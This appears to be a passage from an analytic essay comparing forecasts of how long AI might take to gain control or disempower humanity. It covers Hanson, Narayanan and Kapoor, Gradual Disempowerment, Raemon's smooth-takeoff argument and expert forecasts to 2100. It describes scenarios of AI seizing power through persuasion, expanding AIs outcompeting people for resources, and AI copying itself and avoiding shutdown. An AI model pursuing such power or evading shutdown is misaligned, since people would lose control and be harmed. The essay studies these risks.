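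His estimate in centuries, published in 2012, came instead from asking AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability over the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

That estimate has held up poorly. The pace did not stay constant, and by August 2026 Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development. Hanson's side of the 2008 debate has held up better. Several companies' leading models are within months of one another, and those models got much of their ability from vast amounts of human writing. However, one general method produced most of their skills, whereas Hanson had expected many specialised tools. The main disagreement is unresolved because no AI can yet carry on the research alone.

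The gradual change Hanson expects could also be fast, because he calls change gradual when many competitors share in it, whatever its speed. He has suggested that the world economy, which by his measure doubled about every 15 years in the industrial era, might one day double every month or even every week. At one doubling a month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

### AI as a normal technology

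The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor make the best-known current case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. A new method has to become a useful product, people have to start using it, and organisations then have to rebuild their work around it.

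*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) illustrates the last step with factories. Steam-powered factories had one large engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. Owners gained little when they only replaced this engine with an electric one. The large gains came after they realised that electricity could carry power anywhere in the building, so they could rearrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers, and the whole process took 40 years. Narayanan thinks the same stage has barely begun for AI, even in software engineering.

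AI's unreliability adds to the delay. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company could safely give it those. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, which would make it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that leading models became much more accurate over about two years, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

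In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". As of late 2026, this has mostly been true of the everyday economy. Narayanan points out that the number of radiologists has grown and the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although AI translation was almost as good as human translation nearly ten years ago. Writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, so faster coding leaves most of the job in place.

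Their view of AI research has held up less well. The guide describes the field as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In July 2026, Narayanan said language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science. By November, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He could answer that a computer can check a proof, and AI has always done best where it can check its answers. But many mathematicians would count such proofs among the creative leaps he had in mind.

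Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement, but they don't think this would be enough to produce superintelligence, because many obstacles lie outside the AI. A new medical treatment, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, which no amount of computing can replace. In November 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will study the prospects of self-improvement, among other things. The three still believe that human and organisational change will set the pace.

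None of this implies a slow takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, and say that keeping AI under control doesn't seem particularly hard even if its goals are wrong. They expect change to take decades because hospitals, law firms and factories need that long to reorganise. An AI trying to seize power wouldn't have to wait for most of them. Armies and governments could hold it back by being slow to rely on AI, but the scenarios in which it gains power quickly assume that they come to rely on it quickly.

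The guide argues that AI does harm when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, so society has many chances to intervene. This safeguard is weaker against self-improving AI, because a company uses such an AI in its own laboratory before anyone outside can intervene.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it harder to gain power through persuasion. It could still succeed, since the AI in *AI 2027* needs only officials who already want its help and the political skill of a typical lobbyist.

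### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy, culture and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they need people to function. If AI replaced people in all three, that reason would disappear, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

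People can buy what they need because employers need their work and pay them for it. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and wages for about 60% of income. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human workers, companies that insist on human decisions lose business to companies that don't. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take over, which makes human workers easier to replace.

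People might still get richer for a time. Suppose they start with all the income, and their total income doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. They now have 2% of all income. They can afford twice as many manufactured goods at the old prices, but AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "relative disempowerment", and use "absolute disempowerment" for the stage when people struggle to meet their basic needs.

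Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas used to need human minds to survive, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write stories, pass on ideas and learn from each other's output. An early example was "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, developers trained later models on text that included those conversations, and other companies' models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

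Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't depend on their taxes. AI could supply most of a government's revenue and also staff its police and army. Human soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with obedient machines wouldn't have to worry about that. It might also be able to stop a protest before it started.

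Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them.

This would be disempowerment without a takeover. People could still die if they could no longer afford food or defend their land. Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, but they quote a 2024 forecast by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. He put 40 of those 50 percentage points on control passing between 2030 and 2040 and the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. On that forecast, even a gradual loss of power could end in extinction within about 20 years.

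In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show societies sliding towards disaster without resisting. People respond to what they expect as well as what has already happened. If customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Fear of AI could likewise cause strikes, bans or wars long before AI was powerful enough to justify that fear. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

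Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would weaken as AI companies used their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Countries that limited AI might also fall behind those that didn't. These are good reasons to think resistance could fail, but not that it would fail everywhere. Jedlička's objection makes any smooth timetable less believable, but it doesn't show that the process would be slower, because a war over AI could just as easily push governments to give AI more power.

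### Raemon's 10 to 80 years

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon (2025) imagines a future in which almost everything goes well. In this scenario, AI improves smoothly and is fairly kind to people, developers learn from many experiments on AI of roughly human ability, defensive systems stop any AI that tries to seize power, and everyone agrees to protect Earth. But nobody fully solves alignment, and no single authority governs all the AIs. Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. That guess includes futures in which people become software without clearly agreeing to it.

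His argument, which draws on Hanson, has four steps:

1. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify.
2. At least some of them want to expand as fast as they can, and their copies inherit that wish.
3. They use up everything unclaimed in the solar system, while others race to claim the stars.
4. From then on, they can grow only by taking what someone else has, and people are among the weakest owners.

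A small group of expanding AIs could soon outgrow the rest. Suppose one AI in a thousand puts growth first and doubles its resources twice a year, while the others double theirs once. The fast growers match the others' total resources after ten years. If they are only 10% faster, with 1.1 doublings a year, catching up takes a century.

If its energy use kept doubling, AI would also reach the limit of the Sun's output quickly. That output is about 20 trillion times the power civilisation uses now, which is about 44 doublings. AI would be using all of it after 44 years at one doubling a year, or after 22 years at two. These calculations leave out many practical obstacles, but they show how Raemon's mechanism could lead to an estimate of decades. If energy use grew by only 2% a year, the same 44 doublings would take more than 1,500 years.

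Hanson calls the present a "Dream Time" because wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries. Most of our ancestors had little left after feeding themselves, but modern societies have enough to be generous to outsiders. Raemon expects this to end if minds that copy themselves multiply until they use up the surplus. Hanson agrees about the process but seems to mind it less. Raemon recalls that when someone calls such a future horrifying, Hanson asks whether they are against anything ever changing.

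Raemon considers his estimate of 80 years "very unrealistic", along with all his starting assumptions. He chose those assumptions to answer people who expect to muddle through. He thinks the real outcome would probably come sooner and be less friendly.

AIs that cared about people could prevent this outcome by agreeing early on to restrain the rest. Raemon accepts that this would solve the problem, but they would have to act while they were still the strongest. A commenter pointed out that people could also survive if the owners of a region of space could defend it against any attacker. People who fell behind would then lose their chance at the rest of the universe but keep their home. This objection is serious because sparing Earth would take so little of the AIs' resources, but it depends on the defence holding against every new generation of AI, or on Earth not being worth attacking.

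Another commenter doubted that anyone could plan so far ahead. Someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 might have guessed that it would change the world, but could not have foreseen nuclear weapons or the internet. Any plan for a safe path from steam power to a permanently good future would have failed, and might have done great harm. The commenter also feared that an authority strong enough to restrain every AI would be a tyranny that nobody could escape. Raemon agreed that nobody could have planned the whole industrial revolution, but thought people could still rule out some hopes in advance.

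Other commenters thought Raemon's account of the danger was too complicated. One argued that a large enough gap in power is dangerous even if people remain at the top, since humans carried out the colonial conquests he uses as examples. Another compared humanity's best prospects to a family dog's, which may be loved but has no say in whether the family moves house. That commenter thought it hardly matters whether AI takes five months or 20 years to become superhuman, because people lose their say either way.

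### A decade at 100 times human speed

A few decades may be less time to put things right than it sounds, because AI might, by Amodei's estimate, think up to 100 times as fast as people do. At that speed, a one-hour meeting with a human would last just over four days for the AI, a decade would last 1,000 years, and Raemon's 80 years would last 8,000.

A takeover lasting decades or centuries would give an AI's values a long time to change. Raemon worries that even if the first AIs are kind to people, they might wait a year before agreeing on safeguards. Several generations of successors could come and go in that time, and people would have only that year to notice.

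Physical delays would feel just as long to the AI. A month's wait for a machine part would feel like about eight years, and a takeover that took a few years because the AI had to build factories would feel like centuries.

Subjective time could also make an AI less willing to wait for people's sake. The impatient AI in the earlier example discounted the future by 10% a year and lost 0.9% by waiting a month. If it discounted by 10% for each year it experienced instead, the month would count as more than eight years, and it would lose about 58%. However, an AI doesn't have to base its discounting on experienced time.

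### Forecasts to 2100 and beyond

Forecasts differ most when people estimate the chance of disaster within a fixed period. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.12%.

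The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, so it was broader than the category they had considered for 2100.

An even spread of the sceptics' 30% over the thousand years would put about 2.3 percentage points before 2100, roughly 19 times their figure for an existential catastrophe. Part of the difference arises because the 30% covers a broader category of outcomes, and the rest suggests that they expect most of the danger after 2100. The concerned group seems to expect the opposite. An even spread of their 40% would put only about 3 percentage points before 2100, but they gave 20% for existential catastrophe alone.

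The sceptics, like the other group, gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking. But some sceptics thought that AI would also need great physical abilities to cause a catastrophe, or that many tasks would still require people. Their reasons resemble those of Lee, whose median estimate for self-sufficient AI is 50 years.

The groups talked to each other, but few people changed their minds. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between their views.

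### Which moments the estimates measure

None of these people estimated the time from the start of continuous self-improvement to AI control. The table matches their figures to the five moments set out at the beginning.

| Estimate | Length or date | Moment it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson, 2012 | 200 to 400 years at a constant pace | Human-level AI, shortly before AI becomes superhuman |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Decades | None of the five, since they describe economic change with people in control |
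| Kulveit and colleagues | No figure | AI holds control, but without seizing it |
| Critch, 2024 | 2030 to 2040, then 2040 to 2050 | AI holds control, then the fate of people is final |
| Lee, 2026 | Median of 50 years | AI becomes self-sufficient |
| Raemon | 10 to 80 years after a smooth transition to superhuman AI | The fate of most people is final |
| Forecasting Research Institute | By 2100, or within 1,000 years | Mostly the fate of people, though the longer forecast includes harm that they survive |

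Hanson's estimate of centuries and Lee's of 50 years could both be right even if an AI needed only a few months to gain control once it began improving itself. Raemon starts counting closest to that point, but he assumes that defensive systems stop every early attempt to seize power. His estimate of decades is for how long people might last if those defences worked, so it isn't evidence that a takeover would be slow if the defences failed.
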